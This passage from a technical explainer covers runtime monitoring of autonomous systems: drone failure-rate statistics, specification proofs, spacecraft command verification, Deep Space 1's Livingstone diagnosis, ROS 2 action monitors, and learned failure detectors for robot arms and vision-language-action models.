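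Volocopter aims for the safety of airliners, which Baumeister and colleagues put at one failure per billion flight hours. If an aircraft flies n hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Even if each of the Cochstedt flights had lasted half an hour, they would have totaled six hours, and six hours without a failure would only show that the rate is below one every two hours. Demonstrating a rate of one per billion hours this way would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 300 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft.

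A monitor and its fallback can share this burden with the main system. If the main system fails once in 10,000 hours and these safeguards miss one failure in 100,000, the combined failure rate is one per billion hours. But this holds only if the two fail independently, and a bad position estimate can cause both the autopilot and the geofence monitor to fail. Testing that the safeguards miss no more than one failure in 100,000 would still require about 300,000 failures without a miss.

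The flights also provide little evidence about responses to violations, because the Cochstedt monitors were not connected to the autopilot and the VoloDrone monitor only informed a pilot.

### Proving properties of a specification

A proof about the specification can cover cases that flights miss. Schirmer's tool SpecVerifier lets an engineer add assumptions about the inputs and assertions about the outputs. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for inputs that meet the assumptions but break an assertion.

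One of Schirmer's examples is a monitor with three emergency commands:

- Brake during take-off, possible only below 1 m.
- Open the parachute, when the aircraft is outside the geofence and above 100 m.
- Climb for another landing attempt, possible only in landing mode and at 10 m or higher.

The assertion is that the monitor never gives two of these commands at once. Braking cannot coincide with the others because of its altitude limit. The parachute and the climb could coincide at 120 m, but only if the aircraft were in landing mode outside the geofence. The engineer therefore adds the assumption that the aircraft lands only inside the geofence, and the proof succeeds.

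Many specifications also use earlier values, so the tool proves their assertions by induction. It checks the first steps of a run, where default values replace missing readings, then checks that the assertion holds at the next step if it has held so far. This covers runs of any length. The method sometimes rejects a correct specification, but it never accepts one whose assertions can fail while the assumptions hold.

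Schirmer applied the tool to ten specifications based on interviews with DLR engineers. The people who wrote the specifications had tested them on logs and in simulation and considered them correct. The tool found errors in four, including a division by zero, a missing absolute value and a missing condition.

A fuel monitor was meant to warn when the tank fell below 50%, 25% and 10%, but it calculated the fraction of fuel used instead of the fraction left. With 5% of the fuel left, the result was 0.95, so no warning was active. The error was exposed by an assertion that required the fuel to stay below a level once it had fallen below it. The faulty value started at zero with a full tank and rose during the flight, so the 10% warning was active at the start and then disappeared.

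Another specification checked for a frozen acceleration sensor by comparing six consecutive values. At the start of a run it used zeros for the five missing values, so a first reading of exactly zero counted as a frozen sensor. A fifth specification was meant to choose the more trustworthy of two sensors, but the tool showed that it could choose both if their ratings were equal.

The tool can find such mistakes only if someone writes an assertion that they violate. It could prove, for every input, an assertion that the geofence monitor triggers 45 m before the fence, even though the drone needs 86 m in a tailwind.

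### Why the assumptions need monitors

The proof about the three commands does not cover flights where its assumption fails. If a navigation fault puts the aircraft in landing mode at 120 m outside the geofence, the monitor could command it to open the parachute and climb at the same time.

Schirmer therefore converts the assumptions into checks that run during the flight. A broken assumption does not always break the assertion. For the frozen-sensor monitor, the assumption is that each reading differs from the one before. Two equal readings violate this assumption, but the monitor reports a frozen sensor only after six. So the generated monitor checks the assumptions at every step and starts checking an assertion only when one of its assumptions fails. It keeps checking the assertion for as long as the bad reading can affect the result, since a total over ten readings may remain wrong for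 several steps.

This can also save computing time. In tests on logs of ten million events, the selective monitor took 8% to 64% less time than one that checked everything at every step, when no assumption failed. The saving was largest for assertions that added up many earlier readings. When every event violated an assumption, the selective monitor took 19% to 34% longer. Designers who must guarantee a response time should plan for the slower case, because the assumptions are most likely to fail during an emergency.

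## Checking a plan's actions against their expected effects

The geofence and route monitors on the German drones apply throughout a flight, whichever command the aircraft is carrying out. Operators also want to know whether each command worked. For spacecraft, the European (ECSS) packet standard that defines on-board monitoring has a separate service for this, ST[01]. The standard divides the handling of a command into four stages.

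| Stage | The spacecraft can report success if |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | The command passes checks such as whether it arrived uncorrupted and whether the service that should execute it is available |
| Start | The preconditions for executing it hold |
| Progress | The conditions for the current step hold, if the command has steps |
| Completion | No step has failed and the post-conditions hold |

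If a command fails at acceptance or start, the spacecraft stops processing it. The spacecraft always reports failures, but it reports success only at the stages for which the command requests a report. If a command requests no success reports and the ground receives nothing, the command may have worked, a failure report may have been lost or the software may have crashed.

### When "completed" means that the effect was observed

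The spacecraft checks post-conditions only if the designers have defined some. According to a note in the standard, a report of successful completion means only that the software has checked those post-conditions, not necessarily that the command succeeded. If operators switch on a heater, for example, the meaning of "completed" depends on what the designers chose to check.

| Post-condition | What "completed" shows |
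|---|---|
| None | The software reached the end of its routine |
| The software's own record of the switch reads "on" | The software updated its record |
| The heater draws current | Electricity is flowing through the heater |
| The equipment warms by 2 °C within ten minutes | The heater is doing its job |

Unless a completion report is based on a measurement of the hardware, such as current or temperature, "completed" means only that the software finished. Waiting for the temperature would keep the command open for up to ten minutes, so a designer might base the report on the current and check the temperature separately.

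### How a planner describes an action

Someone has to specify what each command should achieve. If planning software chose the command, its expected effects are already specified, because a planner needs them to find a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. The classic format comes from STRIPS, a planner published in 1971. It describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, the facts that the action makes true or false.

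*RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) uses the example of a rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material on a grid of cells. To move from cell A to cell B, the rover must be at A, and B must be next to A, empty and free of high radiation. After the move, the rover is at B and no longer at A, A is empty, and B is occupied.

The planner represents a state as the set of facts that are true. If S is the state before the action, F the facts that the action makes false and T the facts that it makes true, then

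new state = (S \ F) ∪ T,

where "\" means "without". Suppose S contains "rover at A", "B empty" and "tank at C". The action removes the first two facts and adds "rover at B" and "A empty". The tank stays at C because the planner assumes that an action changes nothing except its listed effects.

A post-condition check can use the same list. After the move, it tests whether the rover is at B and no longer at A.

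### A rover that slips, arrives late or cannot observe the result

STRIPS treats the effects as true immediately after the action, but a real rover takes time to move. Suppose A and B are 10 m apart, "at" means within 1 m, and the rover drives at 0.1 m/s. It should come within 1 m of B after 90 seconds, so the designer sets a limit of 120:

□(move → ♢[0,120] (at B ∧ ¬at A)).

Suppose the wheels slip on sand. They turn far enough to cover 10 m, but the rover advances only 7 m and stops. The check passes if the monitor calculates the position from wheel rotation, but fails at 120 seconds if it uses camera images of the surroundings. The rover has left A without reaching B, so testing only "no longer at A" would have missed the problem. A planner that assumed a failed action had no effect would wrongly start its next plan from A. The software needs a new position estimate before it plans again.

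The check also fails if the rover is only late. If a slope slows the rover to 0.07 m/s, it comes within 1 m of B after about 129 seconds, nine seconds after the check fails. The best response is to wait, whereas the rover that slipped needs another command. The monitor could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the distance to B is still shrinking at the deadline. A limit of 180 seconds would avoid this false alarm, but the rover that slipped would then stand still for 80 seconds, instead of 20, before the monitor reported it.

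Some effects have no sensor to detect them. For example, the planner's "inspect" action makes the fact "tank inspected" true only in the planner's records. The monitor can look for indirect evidence, such as a saved image that shows the tank. The learned checks used with robot arms also judge some results from images. Without any evidence, the verdict should remain undecided. If the software counts an undecided verdict as success, the check proves no more than a completion report without post-conditions, and if it counts the verdict as failure, the rover may repeat the inspection forever.

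### How Livingstone inferred whether a command had worked

Software can sometimes infer an effect that no single sensor measures by combining readings from several. NASA tried this in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft built to test new technology. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the artificial intelligence software that controlled the spacecraft for parts of one week that month. A planner produced the plans, an executive turned them into commands, and a component called Livingstone worked out what state the hardware was in.

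For each command, Livingstone went through these steps:

1. It predicted the next state of the hardware from its previous estimate and a model of the spacecraft's components.
2. It derived what the sensors should show, in coarse terms such as "current is zero".
3. It compared this with the actual readings, which other programs had converted to the same terms.
4. If they disagreed, it searched for the most likely combination of working and failed components that was consistent with the readings.

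The executive could then ask Livingstone for a repair, such as repeating the command or resetting a device.

Suppose the executive switches off a camera whose switch has a position sensor and a current sensor. Assume the switch and the two sensors each fail independently with a probability of one in 1,000.

| Position sensor | Current | Most likely explanation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Not zero | The switch is stuck (1 in 1,000) | Both sensors are wrong (1 in 1,000,000) |
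| On | Zero | The position sensor is wrong (1 in 1,000) | The switch is stuck and the current sensor is wrong (1 in 1,000,000) |

A post-condition check on the position sensor alone would fail in both cases, so it could not tell them apart. Livingstone's method also avoids deciding in advance which instrument to treat as faulty, whereas the designers of Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R made that choice beforehand. But if one fault can affect both sensors, the probabilities in the table no longer hold. The model also gave most components an "unknown" failure state, so that Livingstone could recognise unforeseen failures.

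### What happened on Deep Space 1

Real failures might not have occurred during the experiment, so the team simulated four by feeding the software false readings. This tested the software's diagnosis and response, but not whether the spacecraft's sensors would have revealed a real fault.

| Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|
| The camera's power switch was stuck on | The software tried repeatedly to switch it off, then made a new plan with the camera on |
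| An electronics unit stopped communicating | The software reset the unit |
| A sensor failed | The software blamed the sensor, not the device it measured |
| A thruster valve was stuck closed | The software changed to a different way of controlling the spacecraft's attitude |

For the thruster, Livingstone used the error in the spacecraft's orientation to narrow the fault to one of two valves. It could not determine which one, but the new control mode worked in either case. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), confirms that the software distinguished the failed sensor from a failed device. According to a separate JPL summary, it found the correct response to all four faults.

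Two unplanned software problems exposed limits of the approach. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999) that in one of them, on the second day, the software did not stop the ion engine when expected. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other, a deadlock that had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. A post-condition check would have missed this because there was no command to trigger the check, as with the missing pump commands on the Airbus A340. The ground team noticed because it knew roughly when the engine should stop. An automatic check would have needed a deadline for the command and would have had to run outside the deadlocked executive.

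The team ended that run after about 70% of the run's objectives had been achieved. The team then wrote a six-hour replacement and tested it overnight, but the project decided not to install a fix for the deadlock because there was too little time to test the fix.

During the second run, on 21 May, a reading was lost on its way to the Remote Agent as the ion engine was starting. Without confirmation that the engine had changed state, the software stopped the start-up sequence, and its estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The reading was not resent, so Livingstone could not distinguish a lost message from an engine that had not responded. Bernard and colleagues note that regular updates would have avoided the problem. The mismatch was harmless, and the run achieved the remaining objectives.

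The executive and Livingstone together used about 20% of a 20 MHz processor, and 45% while the planner was also running. NASA later tested a more powerful version of Livingstone on simulated faults aboard the Earth Observing-1 satellite, according to *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*.

### Generating monitors from the planner's descriptions

RVPLAN generates monitors directly from the planner's action descriptions, whereas Livingstone needed a separate model of the hardware. RVPLAN checks only preconditions, because checking an effect requires a time interval in which it should appear, and STRIPS does not provide one. Ferrando and Cardoso argue that checking preconditions also checks many effects, since the effects of one action are usually preconditions of the next.

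In their example plan, the rover moves right, inspects tank 1, moves down twice and inspects tank 2. If the wheels slip during the first move, the monitor reports a violation when the inspection begins, because the rover has to be in the correct cell to inspect the tank. The monitor detects slips in the later moves the same way. However, no action has "tank 1 inspected" or "tank 2 inspected" as a precondition, so the monitor never checks whether either inspection worked, even though these are the mission's two goals.

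RVPLAN writes the preconditions in past-time logic. For the precondition that B is empty, the formula is

H(move → Y(¬occupied S empty)),

where "empty" and "occupied" are observations of B. When the rover moves, it must have observed B to be empty at some point and must not have observed it to be occupied since. An observation therefore never expires. If the rover saw an empty cell an hour ago and has not looked again, the check passes even if something is now in the way.

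The tool can generate a monitor for one plan, with the names of the rover and cells filled in, or a general monitor that covers every rover and every pair of cells. Ferrando and Cardoso measured the overhead of both.

| | Monitor for one plan | General monitor |
|---|---|---|
| After replanning | Must be generated again | Remains valid |
| Time to write the formulas | Grows with the plan, but below 0.1 s | Constant, below 0.1 s |
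| Time to build the monitor | Shorter for plans of up to about 70 actions | Constant, and shorter for longer plans |
| Time to check events | Grows faster with the number of events | Grows more slowly |

They suggest using the plan's own monitor until the general one is ready, then switching to that. The crossover at 70 actions depends on DejaVu, the library that builds and runs the monitors, so it could change with another library. The measurements cover computing time, not how many failures the monitors would detect on a real rover.

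### Effects with deadlines on a relief drone

An earlier system included the time intervals that RVPLAN lacks. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) uses Temporal Action Logic, a notation for describing how actions change the world over time, for both planning and monitoring. In its main scenario, unmanned helicopters use electromagnets to carry boxes of food and medicine to disaster victims.

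When a helicopter tries to pick up a box, the monitor checks

♢[0,5] □[0,1] attached.

Within five seconds, the magnet must start a grip on the box that lasts at least one second. The one-second minimum is necessary because the magnet might grip the box briefly and then lose it. If the magnet grips the box at 4.8 seconds and loses it at 5.3, the monitor reports a violation at once, because it is too late for a new grip to start. The monitor confirms a successful pick-up within six seconds.

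The monitor can also use a flag that is true while an action is running, which lets a designer require an effect to occur at some point during the action or to hold when the action ends. If the expected effect is that the rover is at B, a rover that rolled through B and stopped 3 m beyond it would meet the first requirement but not the second.

The system can generate such checks from the planner's descriptions, but designers choose which ones to use because some violations do not matter and some facts take a lot of resources to measure or require the helicopter to interrupt its work. Each check also has its own recovery procedure, which can correct the planner's assumptions before the planner makes a new plan. For example, if a helicopter fails to take off with a carrier full of boxes, the planner lowers its estimate of how many boxes the helicopter can lift.

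Evaluating the formulas took little computing power. Even in the worst case, with ten samples a second, 5% of the helicopter's 1.4 GHz processor could handle 125 copies of a rule that some condition must never stay false for more than a second. Kvarnström and colleagues found that collecting and processing the sensor data was the more likely bottleneck. They tested parts of the system in flight. The winch and magnet were still under development, so they tested box deliveries only in simulation, using the aircraft's real flight software. They report that the monitors detected a variety of failures but give no detection rate.

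### Side effects and what must stay unchanged

These effect checks test only what an action was supposed to change. If the rover reaches B but knocks over the tank at C on the way, the check "at B and no longer at A" still passes. The planner assumed the tank would stay where it was, but no check tested this.

Repairs can have side effects too. On Deep Space 1, the engine and the solar panels each had a pivoting mount, and both mounts communicated through the same electronics board. Resetting the board could restore contact with the engine's mount, but it also interrupted control of the solar panels. Checking only that the engine's mount responded would not have revealed this interruption.

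One remedy is to predict the complete state after each action and report every difference from the observed state. This would detect the displaced tank if the rover could see it. Kvarnström and colleagues object that many differences don't affect the plan, and that no robot can measure everything all the time. A designer therefore has to choose which facts must stay unchanged.

The plan itself can supply some of them. Picking up a box makes "attached" true, putting it down requires "attached" to be true, and no action in between should change it. The helicopter system finds such links automatically and generates the condition

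picking up U (attached U putting down).

Once the pick-up has succeeded, the box must stay attached until the helicopter starts to put it down. Without this condition, a box dropped early in the flight would go unnoticed until the helicopter reached its destination, because the pick-up check would already have passed. Deliberately releasing the box causes no false alarm, because the condition no longer applies by then. Deep Space 1's executive had a similar mechanism, called a property lock. A task could lock a state it needed, such as a switch being on. If Livingstone's estimate of that state changed, the executive interrupted the task and tried to restore the state.

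These links protect only facts that a later action needs. If the rover knocks over a tank it has already inspected, the rest of the plan still works and no link is broken. Protecting that tank requires a rule for the whole mission, such as "no tank ever moves". A program could generate this rule as well, because none of the rover's actions lists a tank's position among its effects.

The same method would generate a rule that radiation never changes, since no action affects radiation either. Ferrando and Cardoso expect radiation levels to change during a mission, so the rule would be violated even if the rover had done nothing wrong. Detecting the violation would still be useful, because the plan may now lead through a dangerous cell. The method also cannot generate rules about objects missing from the planner's model, such as a power cable that the rover might drive over.

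## Checking whether a robot arm's action worked

After each action by a robot arm, a monitor can check for the effects listed by the planner, using the messages that the robot's programs exchange or camera images of the result. The messages have a known format and are easy to check, but they contain only what the robot's own software has concluded. Images show the object itself, but a learned model has to interpret them and sometimes makes mistakes.

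### How a ROS 2 action works

In ROS 2, long jobs such as driving to another room or closing a gripper usually run as actions. A client program requests the job, and a server program carries it out. Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) illustrate the design with a dishwashing robot.

| Message | Purpose | Dishwashing example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The client requests a job, and the server accepts or rejects it | Wash all the dishes, with extra scrubbing |
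| Feedback | The server reports progress | 40% complete |
| Status | The server reports the state of each accepted goal | Running |
| Result | The server reports the outcome | 25 dishes cleaned |
| Cancellation | The client asks the server to stop | Stop washing |

These messages travel over five separate channels, and several goals can be active at once. Each goal therefore has a unique identifier, and later messages about that goal include it.

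The ROSMonitoring tool places a monitor between client and server. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the monitor intercepts each message and sends it to a separate program, the oracle, which evaluates the rule. The monitor can log violations or filter out the offending messages. That version treated each channel separately, so it could not match a job's acceptance on one channel with its result on another.

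*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, November 2026) added support for whole actions. An engineer names the action once, and the tool generates monitors for all five channels. It labels each message with its step in the action and its goal identifier, and keeps a list of accepted goals. The oracle can then evaluate conditions such as "a navigation goal is active".

### A robot that may drive only with its arm folded

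Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the tool on a simulated Husky, a wheeled base that carries an arm and a gripper. Separate software packages control driving and the arm, and neither has the full state of the other. The monitor enforced three rules:

- □(navigation request → arm folded ∨ arm in carrying pose)
- □(arm request → ¬navigation active)
- □(gripper-opening request → ¬navigation active)

In one test, a program sent the arm a request to unfold while the robot was on a five-metre drive. The arm moved when there was no monitor, but with the monitor running, the request failed and the robot kept driving. In another test, the robot received a command to open its gripper while carrying a box. It dropped the box without the monitor and held on to it with the monitor. Neither test included a request to navigate with the arm in an unsafe pose, so for the navigation rule, they show only that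 it allows safe requests.

The rules also allow a case in which the arm unfolds while the robot drives. Suppose the robot is parked when the arm receives a command to unfold, and a navigation request arrives before the arm has measurably left its folded pose. The arm request passes because no navigation was active when it arrived, and the navigation request passes because the arm still counts as folded. A further rule that no arm action may be running when navigation starts would prevent this.

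It would not cover an example from Paltrinieri and Ferrando, in which the gripper has finished grasping a fixed handle and is still holding it. Driving off would be unsafe even though no arm action is running. The monitor would need to track the state left by the last action as well as the actions in progress.

### Why hiding a message does not stop the robot

The right response to a violation depends on how far the action has progressed. If the arm is already moving and its feedback shows the hand entering a forbidden area, blocking that message only hides the violation from the client, and the server keeps moving the arm. To stop the arm, the monitor has to send a cancellation with the goal's identifier.

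| Where the violation appears | Monitor's response | What happens to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Goal request | Tells the client that the goal was rejected | It never starts |
| Server's acceptance | Cancels the goal and tells the client that it was rejected | It stops if the server complies |
| Feedback or status | Cancels the goal and blocks the message | It stops if the server complies |
| Request for the result | Replies "status unknown" | It continues |
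| Result | Reports the action as aborted | It has already ended |

The monitor has to answer even when it rejects a goal, because a client that received no reply would keep waiting.

Cancelling a goal is less certain than rejecting it. Biggs and colleagues specify that a server can refuse a cancellation, and that its reply lists only the goals it will try to cancel. The effect of cancelling also depends on the hardware. A standard ROS 2 gripper controller holds the fingers where they are when a goal is cancelled. If the gripper has already opened far enough to drop the box, cancelling only stops it from opening further.

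A cancellation is a command, so it needs its own post-condition check, for example that the arm's joints stop moving within half a second. The Husky tests covered only rejections, and Paltrinieri and Ferrando list cancellation among the cases they still have to evaluate.

### The cost of waiting for each verdict

When filtering, the monitor holds each message until the oracle replies. To measure this delay, Paltrinieri and Ferrando used a very short action that calculates Fibonacci numbers, and an oracle that approved every message. Their measurements therefore exclude the time needed to evaluate a real rule.

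Across 7,600 settings, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it. In the largest setting, the monitor increased the time for 400 actions from 0.9 to 8.8 seconds, or about 20 milliseconds per action. With a single client and server, it added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action.

The ratio is high mainly because the actions were so short. An extra 20 milliseconds would add less than 0.1% to a 30-second drive. However, the delay grows with the amount of feedback. The median delay per action rose from 5.5 milliseconds for sequences of two numbers to 16.8 for sequences of 20. The server sends feedback after each additional number, so each extra message adds roughly 0.6 milliseconds. At that rate, an arm that sent feedback 100 times a second would keep the monitor busy about 6% of the time.

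All messages also share one connection to the oracle, so a slow verdict about navigation can delay a message about the arm. The benchmark ran its goals one after another and did not measure this delay. A client's cancel request must also wait for a verdict, which is a good reason to give an emergency stop a separate route.

A monitor may also need to wait to get events in the right order. In a drone example, Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues found that messages from different channels often arrived out of order, which caused frequent wrong verdicts. Holding messages until every channel had delivered one, then releasing the oldest first, removed these errors. But a quiet channel held up all the others, so delays could be long.

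### What a gripper's "succeeded" means

All three Husky rules govern whether an action may start, and none tests whether it worked. A monitor could read the server's result, but "succeeded" is the robot software's own report, much like a spacecraft's report that a command is "completed".

In ros2_control's standard gripper controller (*parallel_gripper_action_controller_impl.hpp*), a report of success may mean only that the measured finger position is close enough to the commanded one, by default within 0.01. If the fingers stop moving before that, the controller aborts the action by default, but a setting can make it report success instead.

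Suppose a robot tries to pick up a 60 mm wide cup by closing its gripper completely, and its controller measures the gap between the fingers in metres.

| What happens | Report with the default setting | Report with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper misses the cup and closes completely | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| The gripper holds the cup and its fingers stop at 60 mm | Aborted | Succeeded |

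With the default setting, the report indicates failure when the gripper is holding a cup and success when it isn't. With the setting on, the report is the same in both cases. Commanding a gap of 60 mm does not help, because the fingers can reach that position with or without a cup.

The result also contains the final position and a flag for whether the fingers stalled. Fingers that stall at 60 mm are decent evidence that the gripper is holding something 60 mm wide, but not of whether it is a bottle of apple juice or a bottle of orange juice of the same size. A post-condition check that distinguishes the two needs evidence from outside the gripper, such as a camera image.

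### Learning preconditions and effects from images

In *ConditionNET*, Sliwowski and Lee (2025) trained a neural network to make this kind of check. The network takes one camera image and a short description of an action, such as "pick up the bottle", and decides whether the image shows the action's precondition, its effect or neither. In this example, a bottle on the table beside an empty gripper is the precondition, a bottle in the gripper is the effect, and a table with no bottle is neither.

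A pretrained vision network first converts the image into numerical features. One trained stage summarises the scene, and another combines the summary with the action description so the network can focus on the relevant objects. For a task involving a spatula, for example, it can ignore broccoli on the table.

The training also uses the relationship between an action, its precondition and its effect. Subtracting the features of the "before" image from those of the "after" image represents what changed. Training makes this difference resemble the description of the action that took place and differ from the descriptions of other actions. Failed attempts are left out of this step because the change does not match the description. Without the matching step, accuracy at detecting failures fell from 96% to 92% on the combined data. A version that also received no action description reached 62%.

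Sliwowski and Lee's main dataset contains 406 successful and 138 failed demonstrations in which people remotely controlled a robot arm to pick up, pour, place and wipe things. They also used 235 demonstrations from an existing dataset with a different robot. They trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

| Method | Accuracy, main dataset | Accuracy, existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ConditionNET | 97% | 89% |
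| Simple classifier using image and text features from CLIP | 86% | 81% |
| Simple classifier using image features from DINO | 72% | 82% |
| FinoNET, which does not receive the action description | 74% | 79% |
| General model that answers questions about images, without robot training | 76% | 62% |

About 75% of the demonstrations in the main dataset succeeded, so a method that always answered "success" would score about 75%. Three of the methods score close to that. ConditionNET does much better, but its test images came from the same laboratory and robot as its training images, and it transferred poorly to robots it had not been trained on.

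On a real robot, the program that runs the task supplies the current action and phase. The monitor compares the expected condition with the network's output and reports a failure after eight mismatched frames in a row. Waiting for eight frames filters out brief errors, but not lasting ones, such as those caused by a cup hidden behind the arm. The monitor pauses during the main part of an action because an image of a half-finished pour, for example, may show neither condition.

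In the real-robot test, this suspension delayed a failure report. A person pulled the arm while it was pouring and caused a spill. The network's answer changed to "neither" at once, but the monitor did not report the failure until the pouring phase had ended. An ordinary variable check, such as a limit on the force at the arm, might have caught the pull immediately. Later the robot failed to grasp a cloth. The monitor detected that the precondition still held, and the robot tried again and succeeded. These are individual demonstrations, so they do not establish a detection rate for a working robot.

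### Detecting failures in vision-language-action models

ConditionNET relies on a program that specifies the current action and phase. A vision-language-action model (VLA) works without such a program, because a single network converts camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Several monitors published in 2026 check for signs of failure while a VLA-controlled robot is moving.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, estimate how much of the task remains from the VLA's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The estimate is a weighted sum of these numbers, trained only on successful demonstrations. If successful runs last μ seconds on average, the expected fraction remaining after t seconds is 1 − t/μ, and the monitor calculates

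score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds. After 15 seconds, 25% of the task should remain. If the estimate is that 60% remains, the score is the difference, 0.35, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 reports a failure. A robot that is merely slow, like the late rover in the previous section, can trigger the same alarm.

In simulation, the team compared this monitor with SAFE, a classifier trained on successes and failures, and Robometer, a separate model that estimates progress from video. The table gives the share of failures detected when 5% of successful runs cause a false alarm.

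| Monitor | Halfway through the run | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 19% | 64% |
| SAFE, using the current step only | 8% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | 37% | 72% |
| Robometer, without further training | 8% | 33% |
| Robometer, after training on these tasks | 34% | 72% |

Whether these rates are useful depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose it fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. Progress Probes would detect 64 of the failures and miss 36. It would also raise 45 false alarms in the 900 successful runs, so about 41% of its alarms would be false.

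Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Progress Probes on a real arm, measuring how often a failed moment received a higher score than a successful one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The rate was 0.78 overall but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, so in that task the method usually rated failed moments as more on schedule than successful ones. Spilled beans occupy a small part of the image, and the arm can move normally during a spill. Oddly, the rate for pouring was 0.84 when training excluded that task. With only 20 runs per task, neither pouring figure is very reliable.

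*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two other signs of failure. One is how far the VLA's activations are from those in its training data, relative to their normal spread. For a single number with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. The other sign is disagreement between successive plans. A VLA typically plans a short series of movements, carries out the first part and plans again, so the old and new plans overlap. If they keep disagreeing, the robot is probably having trouble with the task.

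The monitor smooths this disagreement by giving each new value a weight of 10%. If the disagreement jumps from 0 to a steady 1, the smoothed value takes seven planning steps to pass 0.5. Like a persistence count, smoothing reduces false alarms but delays detection.

VLA-FAIL added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. Across six real tasks, its precision, averaged over all thresholds, ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for one VLA and from 0.63 to 0.96 for the other, where 1 is perfect. Seligmann and colleagues warn that it can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither the activations nor the plans look unusual.

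A monitor that reads a VLA's activations is fast because the VLA has already computed them, but it depends on how the VLA interprets the scene. If the VLA mistakes orange juice for apple juice, it may pick up the wrong bottle smoothly and on schedule. A monitor that checks the result independently is more likely to detect the error. *RAFAIL* (2026) avoids the VLA's activations and tracks the relationships between objects that matter for the task. A large vision-language model labels these relationships in successful demonstrations beforehand, so that model does not need to run during operation.

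### Requirements without a numeric variable

A robot with only a camera may have no numeric variable for "the gripper is holding the cup". Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, replace the missing variable with a distance between images.

An engineer supplies one or more reference images showing the condition. A pretrained network converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The monitor converts each new camera image in the same way and measures the distance from its embedding to the nearest reference embedding. It treats the condition as true if this distance is at most a threshold ε.

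These conditions can then replace numeric comparisons in temporal logic. For example, ♢(grasped ∧ ♢placed) requires a grasp and then a placement. Similarly, "holding U over the box" requires the robot to keep hold of an object until it is over the box.

The monitor can also calculate a margin by subtracting the distance from ε. In one example, the rule is that an object must never be grasped, and ε is 0.409.

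| Frame | Distance to "not grasped" | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

The gripper violates the rule when it grasps the object at frame 15. The shrinking margin gave some warning, but it has no physical unit, so an engineer cannot convert 0.006 into millimetres or seconds.

On five recordings of real robots, the method identified the phases of a task with a mean F1 score of 0.81, against 0.39 for a vision-language model. F1 combines precision, the share of reported cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the monitor reports. The comparison model dates from 2024 and has only about 2 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about how current models would perform.

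### Setting the threshold of a learned check

Engineers have to derive ε from labelled examples. One option is to choose the value with the highest F1 score. Kapoor and colleagues also use conformal calibration, which limits how often the monitor overlooks a condition that is really present:

1. Record n demonstrations and label the frames in which the condition holds.
2. In each demonstration, find the largest distance among those frames.
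3. Sort the n distances and set ε to the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and α is the accepted error rate.

With 19 demonstrations and α = 0.1, k is 18. In a new demonstration of the same kind, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of detecting every frame in which the condition holds. Reducing α to 0.01 requires at least 99 demonstrations, because k would otherwise exceed the number available.

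Whether this makes the robot safer depends on the condition. A generous threshold makes sense for "a hand is near the blade", because missing a real case is dangerous, but for "the cup is on the table" it makes the monitor accept failed placements. A post-condition check often needs the opposite guarantee, a limit on how often it accepts a failure. Engineers can calibrate that limit only with examples of failures.

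In one of the team's own tests, a check was heavily biased towards accepting. On recordings of real robots, the condition "object released" had a recall of 100% but a precision of only 16%, and agreed with the labels in 16% of frames. The monitor must have reported a release in almost every frame. An open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. The monitor still scored 100% for recognising that a release followed a grasp, but this is weak evidence that it can detect releases, because a condition reported in almost every frame will be reported after almost any grasp.

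The labels can be wrong as well. For many of these recordings, Kapoor and colleagues defined "holding" as a gripper signal above 0.5. A gripper that closes on nothing can meet that definition, so a monitor that matched the labels perfectly could still miss a failed grasp.

Calibration also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. New lighting, a different camera angle or an updated VLA can shift the distances, and the guarantee then no longer applies. VLA-FAIL's measure of unusual activations could help detect such a shift, as the height and speed limits did for the German drones' person detector. But this measure has its own threshold, which engineers also have to calibrate on past runs.

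## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

When a monitor misjudges the result of a robot arm's action, the arm usually spills or drops something, but a similar error on a public road can do much more harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

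The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published them together (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and added safety lessons that were outside the scope of both. He advises readers to assume that both investigations present the company as favourably as possible.

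### Before the impact

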